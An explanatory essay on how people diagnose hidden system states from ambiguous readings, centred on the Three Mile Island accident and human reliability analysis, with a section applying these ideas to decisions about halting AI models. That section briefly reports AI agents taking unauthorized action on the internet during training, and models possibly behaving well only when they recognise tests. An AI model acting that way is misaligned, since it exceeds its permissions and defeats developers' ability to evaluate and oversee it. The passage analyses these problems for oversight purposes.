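# Diagnosis under ambiguous indications, from Three Mile Island to AI evaluation signals

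## Diagnosis, human reliability and the decision to halt an AI system

In the study of accidents, a diagnosis is the explanation that people settle on for what they observe of a system, and then act on. They observe indications, such as warning lights, gauges, alarms or test scores, that bear on a state they cannot see directly. A reactor crew, for example, cannot look into the core at full power and has to infer its state from the control panels. When the inference is wrong, skilled people can do great harm while following their training. The crew of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did so in 1979, when they cut back the emergency cooling water because they believed the reactor system was already full.

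Human reliability analysis is the attempt to explain such errors and estimate their probability. Companies that build large AI models now face a decision with a similar structure. The indications are test results and readings of a model's internal activity, and the hidden state is whether the model is misaligned, meaning disposed to act against its developers' intentions. The developers halt training, withhold the model, retrain it or carry on, depending on their diagnosis. Assessing how similar the two cases are requires a few concepts from probability and safety engineering.

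### How readings mislead

An instrument can give a false reading. In January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport with ice on the pressure probe in an engine inlet, which made the thrust reading too high. The plane accelerated slowly, hit the 14th Street Bridge and crashed into the Potomac River.

An instrument can also work correctly but measure something other than what people think it measures. At Three Mile Island, a working control-room light for a valve followed the electrical signal to the valve, regardless of what the valve did. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, count this as an error that the designers made years before the accident. They cite a rule from the process-safety writer Trevor Kletz that instruments should measure the parameter the operator wants to know.

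People can also have sound readings and combine them wrongly. According to Forester and colleagues, operators and managers at Chernobyl in 1986 refused to believe instrument readings and field reports because they had misunderstood the state of the reactor. The Air Florida flight was partly a case of this too. The first officer pointed out that the engine data looked wrong, but the captain overruled the warning. In later simulations of the flight, experienced pilots coped with the same equipment problems.

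These cases look much alike from inside a control room or cockpit because each begins with a reading that does not fit. Gauges sometimes fail, so distrusting one can be reasonable. The operator needs some idea of how much weight to give each reading.

### How much an indication is worth

Take two rival explanations and one indication. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that indication if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. Bayes' rule in its odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states in a line, then gives the new odds between the explanations:

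posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented case, a storage tank leaks on one day in ten, so the odds of a leak are 1:9 before anyone checks for one. A moisture alarm under the tank sounds on 80% of the days with a leak and, because of condensation, on 20% of the days without one. The likelihood ratio of a sounding alarm is therefore 80/20, or 4, which moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13 or about 31%. The alarm has roughly tripled the probability of a leak, but a leak is still less likely than not. Silence is also an indication, with a likelihood ratio of 20/80, and it moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:36, a probability under 3%.

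The ratio is lower when the instrument may be faulty. If there is a one in five chance that the alarm is stuck on, it will sound on 84% of leak days and 36% of dry days. The ratio drops from 4 to about 2.3, and the probability of a leak after an alarm drops from 31% to 21%.

A lamp that shows the alarm has power glows every day, whether or not there is a leak. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. An indication that is equally probable under both explanations carries no information about which is true, however prominent it is on the panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as coming to support a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, which the lamp doesn't do. The valve light at Three Mile Island was nearly as uninformative, because once the signal to close had been sent, the light would look the same whether the valve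 had shut or stuck open.

Suppose finally that a second panel, in another room, repeats the alarm from the same moisture sensor. The probability of a leak stays at 31%. Each further indication should be weighted by its likelihood ratio *given what one has already seen*, and once the first panel has sounded, the second will sound whether or not there is a leak, so its ratio is 1. Multiplying by 4 again, which gives odds of 16:9 and a probability of 64%, would be right only if the second alarm came from a separate sensor whose errors were unconnected to those of the first.

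In real control rooms, readings that appear independent can share a source. *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a 2005 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of two displays that may draw on the same pressure transmitter, and of several water-level readings that may rely on one power supply. A single fault can then shift several readings together. If the shifted readings are still believable, operators can mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

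Nobody calculates likelihood ratios during an emergency, and the true likelihoods are seldom known. People mostly diagnose by rapid pattern matching. Forester and colleagues describe them looking at the symptoms and quickly picking an explanation that seems to match many of them. This considers the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the readings are under the favoured explanation, but ignores the denominator, which is how probable they are under a rival. The readings may fit the rival just as well.

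### Slips, mistakes, omissions and commissions

Forester and colleagues report a count in which human performance problems accounted for 51% of 180 "significant" events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, and estimates of 60 to 90% for system failures across industries. Such percentages are less useful than knowing what kind of failure occurred, because they depend on how far back the analyst traces the causes. Erik Hollnagel, who devised the method CREAM, objected that the 51% was too low because many of the other events resulted from poor design or manufacture, which is also human work.

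A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan, as when an operator reaches for one switch in a row of similar ones and turns its neighbour. Psychologists call it a lapse when the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person faithfully carries out a plan that does not fit the situation. Some mistakes come from applying a familiar rule or procedure where it does not belong, others from reasoning with incomplete knowledge when no known rule applies. Misdiagnosis leads to mistakes. In a violation, a person knowingly breaks a rule without meaning harm, for instance by taking a short cut that has always worked before.

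People usually notice and recover from their own slips quickly where feedback is immediate, because the plant does something they did not intend. Mistakes are much harder for the people making them to notice, because each step goes as planned. Forester and colleagues, following the psychologist James Reason, note that detecting a mistake often takes someone from outside. They also prefer the term "unsafe actions" to "human error", because they hold that operators in serious accidents were mostly doing what was reasonable given their information. The term covers any action or failure to act that leaves the system less safe, whatever the person intended.

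Errors can also be classified by their effect on the plant. An error of omission is the failure to take a needed action, such as starting a backup water supply. An error of commission is a harmful action. The NRC lists shutting off running safety-injection pumps, closing valves and blocking automatic start signals, and it treats the 1979 shutdown of cooling water as the classic example. Either kind of error can be a slip or a mistake. For example, one operator may forget to start a pump, while another leaves it off in the belief that the core has plenty of water. Both commit the same omission, but a reminder would help only the operator who forgot, because the other has misdiagnosed the plant's condition.

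### Probabilistic risk assessment and the human failure event

Until the 1970s, American regulators judged a reactor design by whether it could survive a list of severe but "credible" accidents, each combined with the worst single equipment failure. This approach left out sequences of several ordinary failures, some of which might be more likely than the accidents on the list. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Atomic Energy Commission ordered, was the first large attempt to address this gap. It used probabilistic risk assessment, which identifies the sequences of failures that could lead to accidents and uses them to calculate how often accidents will happen.

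The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of a main cooling pump, and draws an event tree that branches at each safety function on whether it works. A fault tree for each function traces that function's failure to basic events such as "backup pump fails to start". If, for illustration, the main pump stops once in ten years, the backup fails to start automatically one time in a thousand, and the crew then fail to start it by hand one time in ten, the core loses cooling at a rate of 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 a year, or once in 100,000 years.

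The crew's failure in that product is a human failure event. The model includes it as a basic event, next to the component or function that it disables. The NRC wants analysts to define it for the particular plant and sequence, with a time limit where possible. One example is failing to begin an emergency form of cooling within five minutes after reactor pressure reaches 2,400 pounds per square inch. Human reliability analysis provides the event's probability. The NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) describes two stages. Analysts first study the scenario, the procedures and the operators' tasks, and then estimate the probability that the crew will fail either to diagnose that the action is needed or to carry it out.

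Having a second person check a decision can amount to counting one source twice. Suppose a crew and the supervisor who checks its decision each fail one time in ten. The check makes the accident ten times rarer if their failures are independent, but adds almost nothing if the supervisor reads the same panel and draws the same wrong conclusion. For first rough calculations, the NRC therefore advises a probability of at least 0.1 for a single human failure during an accident, and generally at least 0.05 for several failures all occurring in one sequence. This amounts to assuming that the second failure follows the first about half the time.

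Analysts long left errors of commission out of these models. They could work through a procedure and ask what follows from each skipped step, but the harmful actions a crew might add seemed endless. The NRC responds that the conditions leading to such an action may be rare, but can make it very likely when they are present. In the ATHEANA method, these conditions are called an error-forcing context.

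### The decision to halt, withhold or retrain a model

The people who decide whether to halt an AI model are mostly the developer's own executives. Anthropic published the first company framework for such decisions in 2023. In it, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), leaves more to judgment. The company publishes Risk Reports on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks, and it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

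OpenAI and then Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after AI agents in test environments took unauthorized action on the internet, Nolan reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its latest model and said the delay could last longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

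Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case against hidden misalignment on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, the training that the models actually had, and a direct assessment of their behaviour. The report also lists the limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its good behaviour there is about as probable as a sound model's, and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

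A developer can err by continuing with a misaligned model or by stopping a sound one. In the first case, Anthropic most wants to rule out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Stopping a sound model forfeits the benefits it would have brought, and Anthropic argues that it can also reduce safety, because if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also loses revenue when it stops, so outsiders have reason to examine that argument closely, but the harm to safety is still a real consideration against stopping.

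A developer deciding whether to halt a model can compare the expected losses from continuing and from stopping. Let p be the probability that the model is misaligned, L the loss from continuing if it is, and S the loss from stopping if it is not. Stopping is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × S, or equivalently when the odds of misalignment exceed S/L. If L is twenty times S, the threshold is odds of 1 to 20, a probability just under 5%, so a developer can be right to halt a model even if it thinks misalignment is quite unlikely.

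Developers can halt a model on enough suspicion alone, but to retrain it they must diagnose the cause so they can choose what to change. If the diagnosis is wrong, retraining may remove the behaviour that served as the indication and leave the underlying disposition in place.

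## What the instruments showed at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power. Before 7 a.m., the water in the reactor had dropped enough to expose as much as two-thirds of the core. During those three hours, the control room instruments gave considerable evidence that the reactor was losing water, but for most of that time the crew believed it had too much. President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to find out why. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) traced the accident mainly to people and organizations, and found that the equipment was good enough to have kept it minor.

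### How the plant worked

The reactor, known as TMI-2, had two separate circuits of water. In the primary circuit, pumps pushed water through the core, where the uranium fuel heated it, and on to two steam generators. There the heat passed through metal tubes into the second circuit, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. Feedwater pumps supplied the steam generators with water. If they stopped, the plant lost both its electricity output and its main way of removing heat from the primary circuit.

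High pressure kept the primary water liquid, which was necessary because steam cools fuel much less well. Water boils at 212°F in the open air, but at the plant's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi) it stays liquid up to roughly 645°F. If the pressure drops far enough, hot water starts to boil without any further heating.

The pressurizer, a tall tank joined to the primary circuit by a pipe at its base, controlled the circuit's pressure. It held water in the lower part and steam above. Steam compresses easily and water hardly at all, so the steam cushioned the circuit when its water expanded or shrank. Operators also used the pressurizer's water level to judge how much water the whole circuit held, since TMI-2 had no gauge for the water level over the core. This normally works well, because when the rest of the circuit is full of liquid, any water gained or lost changes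 the level in the pressurizer.

The pilot-operated relief valve, on top of the pressurizer, opened automatically when pressure reached 2,255 psi and should have shut again at 2,205. Steam and water from it ran down a discharge pipe to a drain tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Operators could shut off the outlet if the relief valve stuck open by closing a second valve, the block valve, between the pressurizer and the relief valve. A relief valve that sticks open lets coolant escape from the primary circuit, which is a small loss-of-coolant accident. The plant had a high-pressure injection system to replace lost coolant. When pressure fell too low, two large pumps started automatically and forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the circuit.

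### From 4:00 to 6:22

The feedwater pumps stopped 36 seconds after four o'clock, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that operated some valves in the feedwater purification system. Two seconds later the turbine shut down. The steam generators were no longer removing enough heat, so the primary water expanded, pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended fission. Radioactive material left in the fuel still gave off about 6% as much heat as before.

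Up to this point the plant was working as designed. At 13 seconds, pressure fell below 2,205 psi. The electric power holding the relief valve open went off, but the valve stayed open.

Four men were running the unit: William Zewe, the shift supervisor; Fred Scheimann, the foreman; and Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, the control room operators. At 14 seconds, one of the operators saw that the emergency feedwater pumps had started. He missed two lights showing that a valve was closed on each of the pumps' lines, so no water was reaching the steam generators. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody has explained why he missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Faust opened the valves at eight minutes. The delay did not significantly affect the damage, but it gave the crew a second problem to diagnose during the critical first minutes.

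Meanwhile the water level in the pressurizer had dipped, then begun to climb at 48 seconds. It was still climbing at two minutes, when pressure dropped sharply and high-pressure injection came on. Frederick let the injection run for about two and a half minutes, then shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the primary circuit began to boil, the pressurizer level rose further, and the crew started draining water from the circuit through a pipe called the let-down line.

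In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of the circuit's capacity, left through the relief valve and the let-down line, an average of 320 gallons a minute. Injection at full flow would have added water about three times as fast as it was lost, but the throttled pump replaced less than a third of the loss. This comparison is rough because the leak rate changed with the pressure, but it agrees with the Kemeny Commission's finding that full injection would have prevented core damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

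Shortly after 5:00 the four pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The crew feared that the shaking would wreck the pumps or the pipes. As they had been trained to do, they stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow through the core. By about 6:00, radiation alarms in the containment building indicated that some fuel rods had burst. At 6:15 the water was below the top of the core. The operators closed the block valve at 6:22.

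### The valve light

After the relief valve at TMI-2 stuck open a year before the accident, the plant's owners added an indicator light to the control panel, but they wired it to the valve's control signal. The light was on while electric power held the valve open and went out when the power went off. It went out on March 28, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut.

The light would have been dark whether the valve had shut or had jammed open after the power went off, so the dark light's likelihood ratio for shut versus open is close to 1. It is not exactly 1, because an electrical fault can also hold a relief valve open by keeping the power on. The light would then stay lit, so a dark light rules out that kind of failure.

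A dark light is only weak evidence that the valve has shut, as some invented numbers illustrate. If one stuck valve in ten is stuck for electrical reasons, the light goes dark in 90% of cases where the valve sticks and in essentially all cases where it shuts. The likelihood ratio in favour of "shut" is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the valve sticks once in 50 openings, the odds that it has shut are 49 to 1 before the crew checks the light and about 54 to 1 after they see that it is dark. A crew that believes the light shows the valve's actual position, and wrongly goes dark for only one stuck valve in a hundred, will use a ratio of 100 and get odds of 4,900 to 1.

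Both sets of odds favour a closed valve, so at 13 seconds it was reasonable to think that the valve had probably shut. A couple of moderately strong later indications to the contrary would make a valve stuck open the better explanation if the odds were 54 to 1, but not if they were 4,900 to 1. At the higher odds, an operator who saw a hot pipe or a strange pressure reading could sensibly look for another cause.

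The plant's emergency procedures did not help. Operators memorized the procedure for pressurizer failures and used it to diagnose faults. One symptom it listed for a stuck-open relief valve was that the valve had failed to close. The crew needed to find out exactly that, and the most obvious instrument for checking it was the light. The procedure also listed a hot discharge pipe and raised pressure and temperature in the drain tank, which were real evidence. According to the Kemeny Commission, it did not say that a stuck-open relief valve is a loss-of-coolant accident that continues until someone closes the block valve.

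### Level up, pressure down

The pressurizer level gauge measured the height of water in one tank, and seems to have done so well enough. The crew used it to judge the amount of water in the whole primary circuit, which works only while the rest of the circuit is full of liquid.

When the pressurizer leaks at the top, its water level no longer reliably indicates how much water is in the reactor. Steam escapes through the open valve, the pressure at the top of the tank drops, and water from the rest of the circuit flows towards the opening. When the pressure has fallen far enough, the hot water around the fuel boils. Steam takes up much more room than the water it came from, so the bubbles push the remaining water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. Similarly, when someone opens a warm, shaken bottle of soda, foam climbs into the neck while the bottle is losing its contents. At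 TMI-2 the gauge showed a nearly full tank while steam was replacing water in the core.

Boiling caused only part of the rise in water level. In the first minute the operators had started an extra pump because the water was shrinking as it cooled, and more water was coming in than the relief valve was letting out. When the steam generators boiled dry, the primary water heated up again and expanded. These ordinary causes accounted for much of the rise in the first few minutes. Boiling became the main cause after about five and a half minutes, but the indicated level kept rising, which made the readings harder to interpret.

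| What is happening | Pressurizer level | Primary pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection is overfilling an intact circuit | Rises | Rises, as the steam cushion is squeezed |
| A pipe breaks low in the circuit | Falls | Falls |
| The relief valve on top of the pressurizer is stuck open | Rises | Falls |

A rising level alone is about as likely from a stuck relief valve as from too much injection, so, like the light, it does little to distinguish them. A rising level combined with falling pressure distinguishes them sharply. George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 and recognized that the combination was strange. He later testified that he had never seen the level go off the top of the scale while the pressure was low. The control room crew likewise said they had never seen anything like the accident as a whole, in the plant or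 in their training simulators. They could see that the readings did not fit an overfilled circuit, but they had no other explanation ready that fit.

After injection began, the temperature of the primary water became constant while its pressure kept falling. The crew should have recognized a loss-of-coolant accident from these two readings. The panel showed both but, as the Kemeny Commission noted, did not directly indicate that the combination meant the water was turning to steam, so someone had to think to compare the readings with the boiling point. The operators were generally familiar with the idea, but they had no specific training in the danger of boiling in the core.

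Their training did cover the danger of "going solid", which means filling the entire circuit, including the pressurizer, with water. Without a steam cushion, a small change in temperature or in the amount of water produces a large swing in pressure, which can damage pipes and valves. Operators therefore learned to keep the pressurizer level within a set band. Frederick told the Commission that the fast-rising level had convinced him that injection was excessive and "we were soon going to have a solid system."

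Cutting injection was the right response to that diagnosis. A competent operator who believed the circuit was nearly full, with 1,000 gallons a minute still coming in, would turn down the pumps, and it would make sense to drain water through the let-down line too. In human reliability analysis, Frederick's error counts as a mistake rather than a slip, because he did what he meant to do.

The crew might still have kept the injection pumps on if they had compared the consequences of each error. Overfilling the circuit makes pressure hard to control and may damage the system, but uncovering the core can destroy it. Because the second outcome is so much worse, even a small probability of a leak is a reason to keep injecting water and accept a completely full system for a while. The crew's training had emphasized the danger of overfilling, and they did not recognize the danger to the core for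 over four hours.

### The discharge pipe and the drain tank

A sensor on the discharge pipe measured the temperature just downstream of the relief valve. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as an indication of an open valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. Zewe remembered readings of about 230°F that morning, and the recorded temperatures reached 285°F.

The crew had two innocent explanations for the hot pipe. One was that the relief valve or a neighbouring one had been leaking slightly, so the pipe was always warm. Zewe had seen about 198°F in the logs and remembered earlier readings just over 200°F. The plant's procedure required the crew to close the block valve if the pipe went above 130°F, but it had been well above that for weeks and no one had closed the valve. The other explanation was heat left over from when the relief valve opened at the start,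 which Zewe expected to keep the pipe hot for some time.

The later someone read the pipe temperature, therefore, the more strongly a high reading suggested an open valve. In the first minutes, a hot pipe was almost as likely with a closed valve as with an open one. As time passed, a pipe behind a closed valve should have cooled towards its usual 200°F or so, while one behind an open valve would stay well above that. After an hour, leftover heat was a poor explanation for a temperature that had not fallen. The operators could have watched the trend, but management had not given them adequate information about what temperatures to expect after the valve opened. A small, persistent leak had also kept the readings high for weeks, which made the written limits look meaningless.

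Readings from the drain tank at the end of the pipe were, in principle, better evidence. Steam from the relief valve raises the tank's pressure, temperature and water level, so these rise a little and stop if the valve opens for a few seconds, but keep rising if it sticks open. By 4:11 the tank had filled and was overflowing, and at 4:15 the rising pressure burst its protective disc, which sent more water onto the containment floor. After that the pressure gauge was misleading, because a burst tank cannot hold pressure and anyone checking for the first time would have found a low reading.

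The tank's gauges were on the back of the control panel, where someone working at the front could not see them. The Kemeny Commission listed the placement of key indicators there among the control room's faults. The gauges could have helped most in the first fifteen minutes, when Frederick and Faust were busiest at the front.

### The sump, the alarms and the printer

Water from the relief valve also reached the sump, a pit that collects leakage at the bottom of the containment building. A high-level alarm sounded at 4:11. About ten minutes later, someone in the auxiliary building phoned to say an instrument showed more than six feet of water in the sump. Frederick checked the control room computer, which gave the same reading.

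The sump level did not show which pipe or valve was leaking, but so much water would not have collected there if the circuit had been intact. The temperature and pressure in the containment building were also rising, as they would if hot steam were escaping into it. The crew treated these symptoms separately. They turned on cooling equipment and fans to lower the temperature. Frederick did not know where the water had come from and thought it might be radioactive, so he recommended stopping the pumps that were sending it out of the building. This was sensible and kept more contaminated water from leaving containment, but it did not lead anyone to the relief valve.

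At about 4:20 the instruments that counted neutrons from the core read higher than normal. Water absorbs neutrons and slows them down, so steam bubbles in the reactor let more of them reach a detector. A nuclear physicist with time to think might have inferred from the high count that there was steam in the reactor, but an operator who believed the reactor was full of water would have seen only another odd reading.

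More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. Each meant that some quantity had crossed its limit, and several were useful. But together they gave the operators hardly any information, because a sudden shutdown sets off many alarms whether or not a valve has stuck. The operators could not silence the unimportant ones, and Faust told the Commission that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Many alarms were lit even in normal operation; one shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52.

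A computer printed the alarms in sequence, which could have helped the crew reconstruct how the trouble had developed. But the printer fell more than an hour behind the alarms, and it once jammed and lost part of the record. Several instruments also went off scale because their designers had not expected anyone to need them during an accident.

### Closing the block valve

By six o'clock more people had arrived or joined by telephone. Shortly afterwards Kunder joined a conference call with Gary Miller, the station manager; John Herbein, a vice president of the company that ran the plant; and Leland Rogers, the site representative of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier. Rogers recalled asking whether the block valve was shut. Kunder did not know and sent someone to find out, and Rogers soon heard that it was.

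Frederick gave a different account, testifying that the operators closed the block valve at the suggestion of a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift. Later histories generally credit this supervisor, Brian Mehler, who noticed the high discharge temperature and suspected the relief valve. But Frederick also testified that he and his colleagues closed the block valve because they could think of nothing else to do. The Commission left the question open. The accounts are partly compatible, because a tired crew may well accept a suggestion without accepting the diagnosis behind it.

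Closing the block valve was an easy way to test whether the relief valve was open, as well as a repair. It would stop the leak and let pressure recover if the relief valve was open, but would change almost nothing if the relief valve was already shut. Because these results differed, the rise in pressure that followed was much stronger evidence than the light had ever been. The crew could have made the same test at any time in the previous two hours.

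Even then, the operators did not conclude that if the relief valve had been open since four o'clock, the circuit had been losing water all that time and needed refilling at once. They did not restore full injection until about 7:20, almost an hour later, and then kept it on for only 18 minutes. During the delay, parts of the core reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. The Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods, and thought that parts of the fuel might have reached their melting point. An NRC study suggested that up to a few tons of fuel might have turned liquid at lower temperatures by dissolving in the damaged cladding, but an analysis by Argonne National Laboratory found this unlikely. When engineers examined the inside of the reactor years later, they found that about half the core had melted.

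### The argument over "operator error"

Other investigations concluded that equipment failures had started the accident and operator error had caused it. The Kemeny Commission accepted that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on, and it called inappropriate operator action the major factor in making the accident serious. But it rejected operator error as the fundamental cause and attributed the operators' confusion to four failings. Their training had prepared them for normal running but not for serious accidents. The procedures were confusing enough to lead a reader to the wrong action. Warnings from earlier events had not reached them, including one that a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote 13 months before the accident, after the crew at another plant had made the same mistake. The control room was seriously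 deficient under accident conditions.

The NRC also commissioned an inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. Its report, published in January 1980, likewise found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, not hardware. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* grants that the crew made some errors, but accuses both inquiries of using "weasel words" about them. It complains that the inquiries listed contributing factors without addressing the errors directly, and that "operator error" remained the popular explanation.

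Some of the evidence does count against the crew. They had temperature limits for the discharge pipe in writing, knew the sump was filling, and could see the pressure falling. The Kemeny Commission said that they did not heed these indications, and it did not excuse them. But many others shared this failing, which is evidence against blaming it on these four men in particular. Engineers and managers who came in later, with less to do at the controls, also struggled to understand the plant. Similar misunderstandings existed at the operating company, its suppliers and the NRC. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers. There is little reason to expect that four other licensed operators with the same training would have done better at the same panel.

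The regulators had made a related mistake about which accidents to prepare for. They had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, where automatic equipment has to do everything because people have no time to act. A small leak develops slowly enough for operators to help or do harm. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the Kemeny Commission that the prevailing "mindset" saw the operator as a force for good, so leaving him out of the calculation was the cautious choice. At Three Mile Island, however, the operators turned down an automatic system that was working.

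The Reactor Safety Study, an early probabilistic risk assessment, had already shown that small breaks were much more likely than large ones and could do as much damage. American reactors had by then run for a combined total of more than 400 years. The Kemeny Commission found that, given the study's probabilities, an accident like this one should have been expected in that time. The NRC had not used the study systematically in its design reviews.

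## Why a wrong diagnosis survives contrary evidence

The Three Mile Island crew believed for more than two hours that the reactor had too much water, while the pressure fell, the drain tank burst and the sump filled. Psychologists call it fixation when people keep a diagnosis as evidence against it accumulates. *Behind Human Error* (1994), by the cognitive engineer David Woods and colleagues, reserves the word for cases where a mistaken belief or action persists even though people had cues available that could have made them reconsider. Something about the situation must also have steered them towards the wrong answer, so an operator who only lacks the knowledge is not fixated. The first assessment usually fits the early information well, and it becomes a problem when people keep it as the incident develops.

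Woods and the psychologist Véronique De Keyser described three ways that fixated people behave. Some jump from one hypothesis to another but never consider the right one. Others repeat the same action or recheck the same gauge, often knowing that this isn't working. Still others carry on as if all were well and discount every sign of trouble.

### How a first explanation takes hold

The NRC's review of research on cognition explains diagnosis with a theory by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. People fit what they observe into a "frame", the story, mental map or remembered pattern that currently ties the observations together. Operators learn frames in training, for example that a rising water level in a steam generator, together with radiation alarms, means a burst tube. In an emergency they match the first symptoms to a frame they already have, often without noticing.

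The frame then affects what operators look at. An operator who suspects a burst tube will check the radiation monitors first, and each reading that fits adds detail to the frame. People do not look for another frame until something surprises them. When a reading does not fit, they may question the frame, compare it with others or replace it, but they may also keep it and discount the reading. Discounting the reading is the right response if the reading is wrong. The NRC's list of failures therefore includes dropping a sound frame too soon as well as keeping a bad one too long.

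The second failure is especially likely when strong early cues point to a plausible but wrong answer, and the cues for the right answer arrive later and are weaker. *Behind Human Error* calls these garden-path problems and attributes the failure to a mismatch between the problem and a way of reasoning that works most of the time.

The earlier calculation for the relief valve shows how a wrong diagnosis can survive contrary evidence without any single foolish step. After the light went dark, the odds that the valve had shut were about 54 to 1. Suppose four more readings arrive, each three times as likely if the valve is open as if it is shut, even allowing for the readings before it. Together they favour "open" by 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so the odds become 81 to 54 that the valve is open, a probability of 60%. A crew that takes the readings one at a time may never reach that conclusion. The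 first reading lowers the odds of "shut" only to 18 to 1, so the crew reasonably attributes it to something else. If they then forget it and start from 54 to 1 again for each new reading, they will arrive at 18 to 1 four times and dismiss all four readings.

### A leaking relief valve in the simulator

Fifteen years after the accident, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, reported how other crews had handled a very similar fault. By then American operators followed detailed written procedures step by step in emergencies, and the researchers wanted to know whether crews still had to diagnose anything themselves. They filmed crews on the training simulators of two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant, some from the regular shifts and some made up of licensed office staff, took part in each of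 two emergencies, for a total of 38 cases. The researchers then searched the recordings for anything the crews said or did that no procedure step had called for.

One emergency began with a total loss of feedwater. The procedure required the crews to open the pressurizer's relief valve briefly and close it again, but the valve kept leaking while the panel showed it closed. At first the pressurizer's level and pressure both fell. The crews could reasonably explain this without a leak, because they were cooling the primary circuit by lowering the pressure in the steam generators. But the cooling could not explain what happened later, when the level rose while the pressure kept falling, steam collected at the top of the reactor vessel and the drain tank filled.

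At the first plant, five of the eight crews analyzed worked out that steam was leaking from the pressurizer. At the second, three of the ten crews closed the block valve as a routine step, so they had no leak to find. Five of the other seven identified the leak. Across both plants, a third of the crews that faced the leak, five out of 15, never identified it. Roth and colleagues suggest that about 10% of crews fail to reach a fully adequate diagnosis in events of this kind, which looks too low for this fault. They also note that the procedures would eventually have led the crews to prevent severe core damage without a correct diagnosis, but only after conditions had become much worse.

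At the first plant, one crew found the leak and another came close. In the crew that found it, the shift supervisor reasoned that the leak had to be in the steam space of the pressurizer, and a colleague suggested closing the block valve to see what happened. When they closed it, the pressure in the drain tank stopped rising. The other crew noticed the same main symptoms. Their supervisor asked what was wrong with the tank and wondered in passing about a relief valve, and later about a failed pump seal, but nobody pursued the relief valve idea or considered closing the block valve. The supervisor concluded, "We have a problem but it is not yet critical," and the crew went back to restoring the feedwater.

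In one crew at the second plant, three of the four members happened to know the scenario in advance. They took care to give their supervisor all the readings he needed to find the leak, without putting the readings together for him, and he still never suspected the valve.

### How contrary evidence gets lost

The supervisor had the evidence but could not combine it. Other crews lost evidence in different ways, and a remedy for one problem may not help with another.

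A crew may explain a reading away, because an explanation that covers one reading is easy to find when several things have already gone wrong in the plant. One crew at the first plant blamed the rising pressurizer level on the let-down line, which was in fact out of service and so was not draining water from the circuit. This could have raised the level, but it could not have put steam in the reactor vessel. The crew never realized that the circuit was leaking.

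A crew may also never look at the contrary evidence. In the study's other emergency, high-pressure water from the primary circuit leaked into a low-pressure system used for cooling the reactor after shutdown. A relief valve in that system discharged into a tank inside the containment building, the tank burst, and the resulting radiation alarms looked like those of an ordinary leak inside the building. An earlier alarm had indicated high pressure in the low-pressure system, but it came just before the reactor shut down, among many others. In the version at the first plant, five of the 11 crews noticed this alarm, checked the system's gauges and found abnormal readings. Of the other six, four identified the problem only after an instructor, playing an operator elsewhere in the plant, phoned to tell them about it. In one of these six crews, somebody had called out the alarm, but nobody followed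 it up, and afterwards the whole crew said they had known nothing about it.

According to the NRC, one reason for such lapses is that an operator with a hypothesis looks harder for readings that would confirm it than for readings that would contradict it. The operator may therefore never have to explain the contrary evidence.

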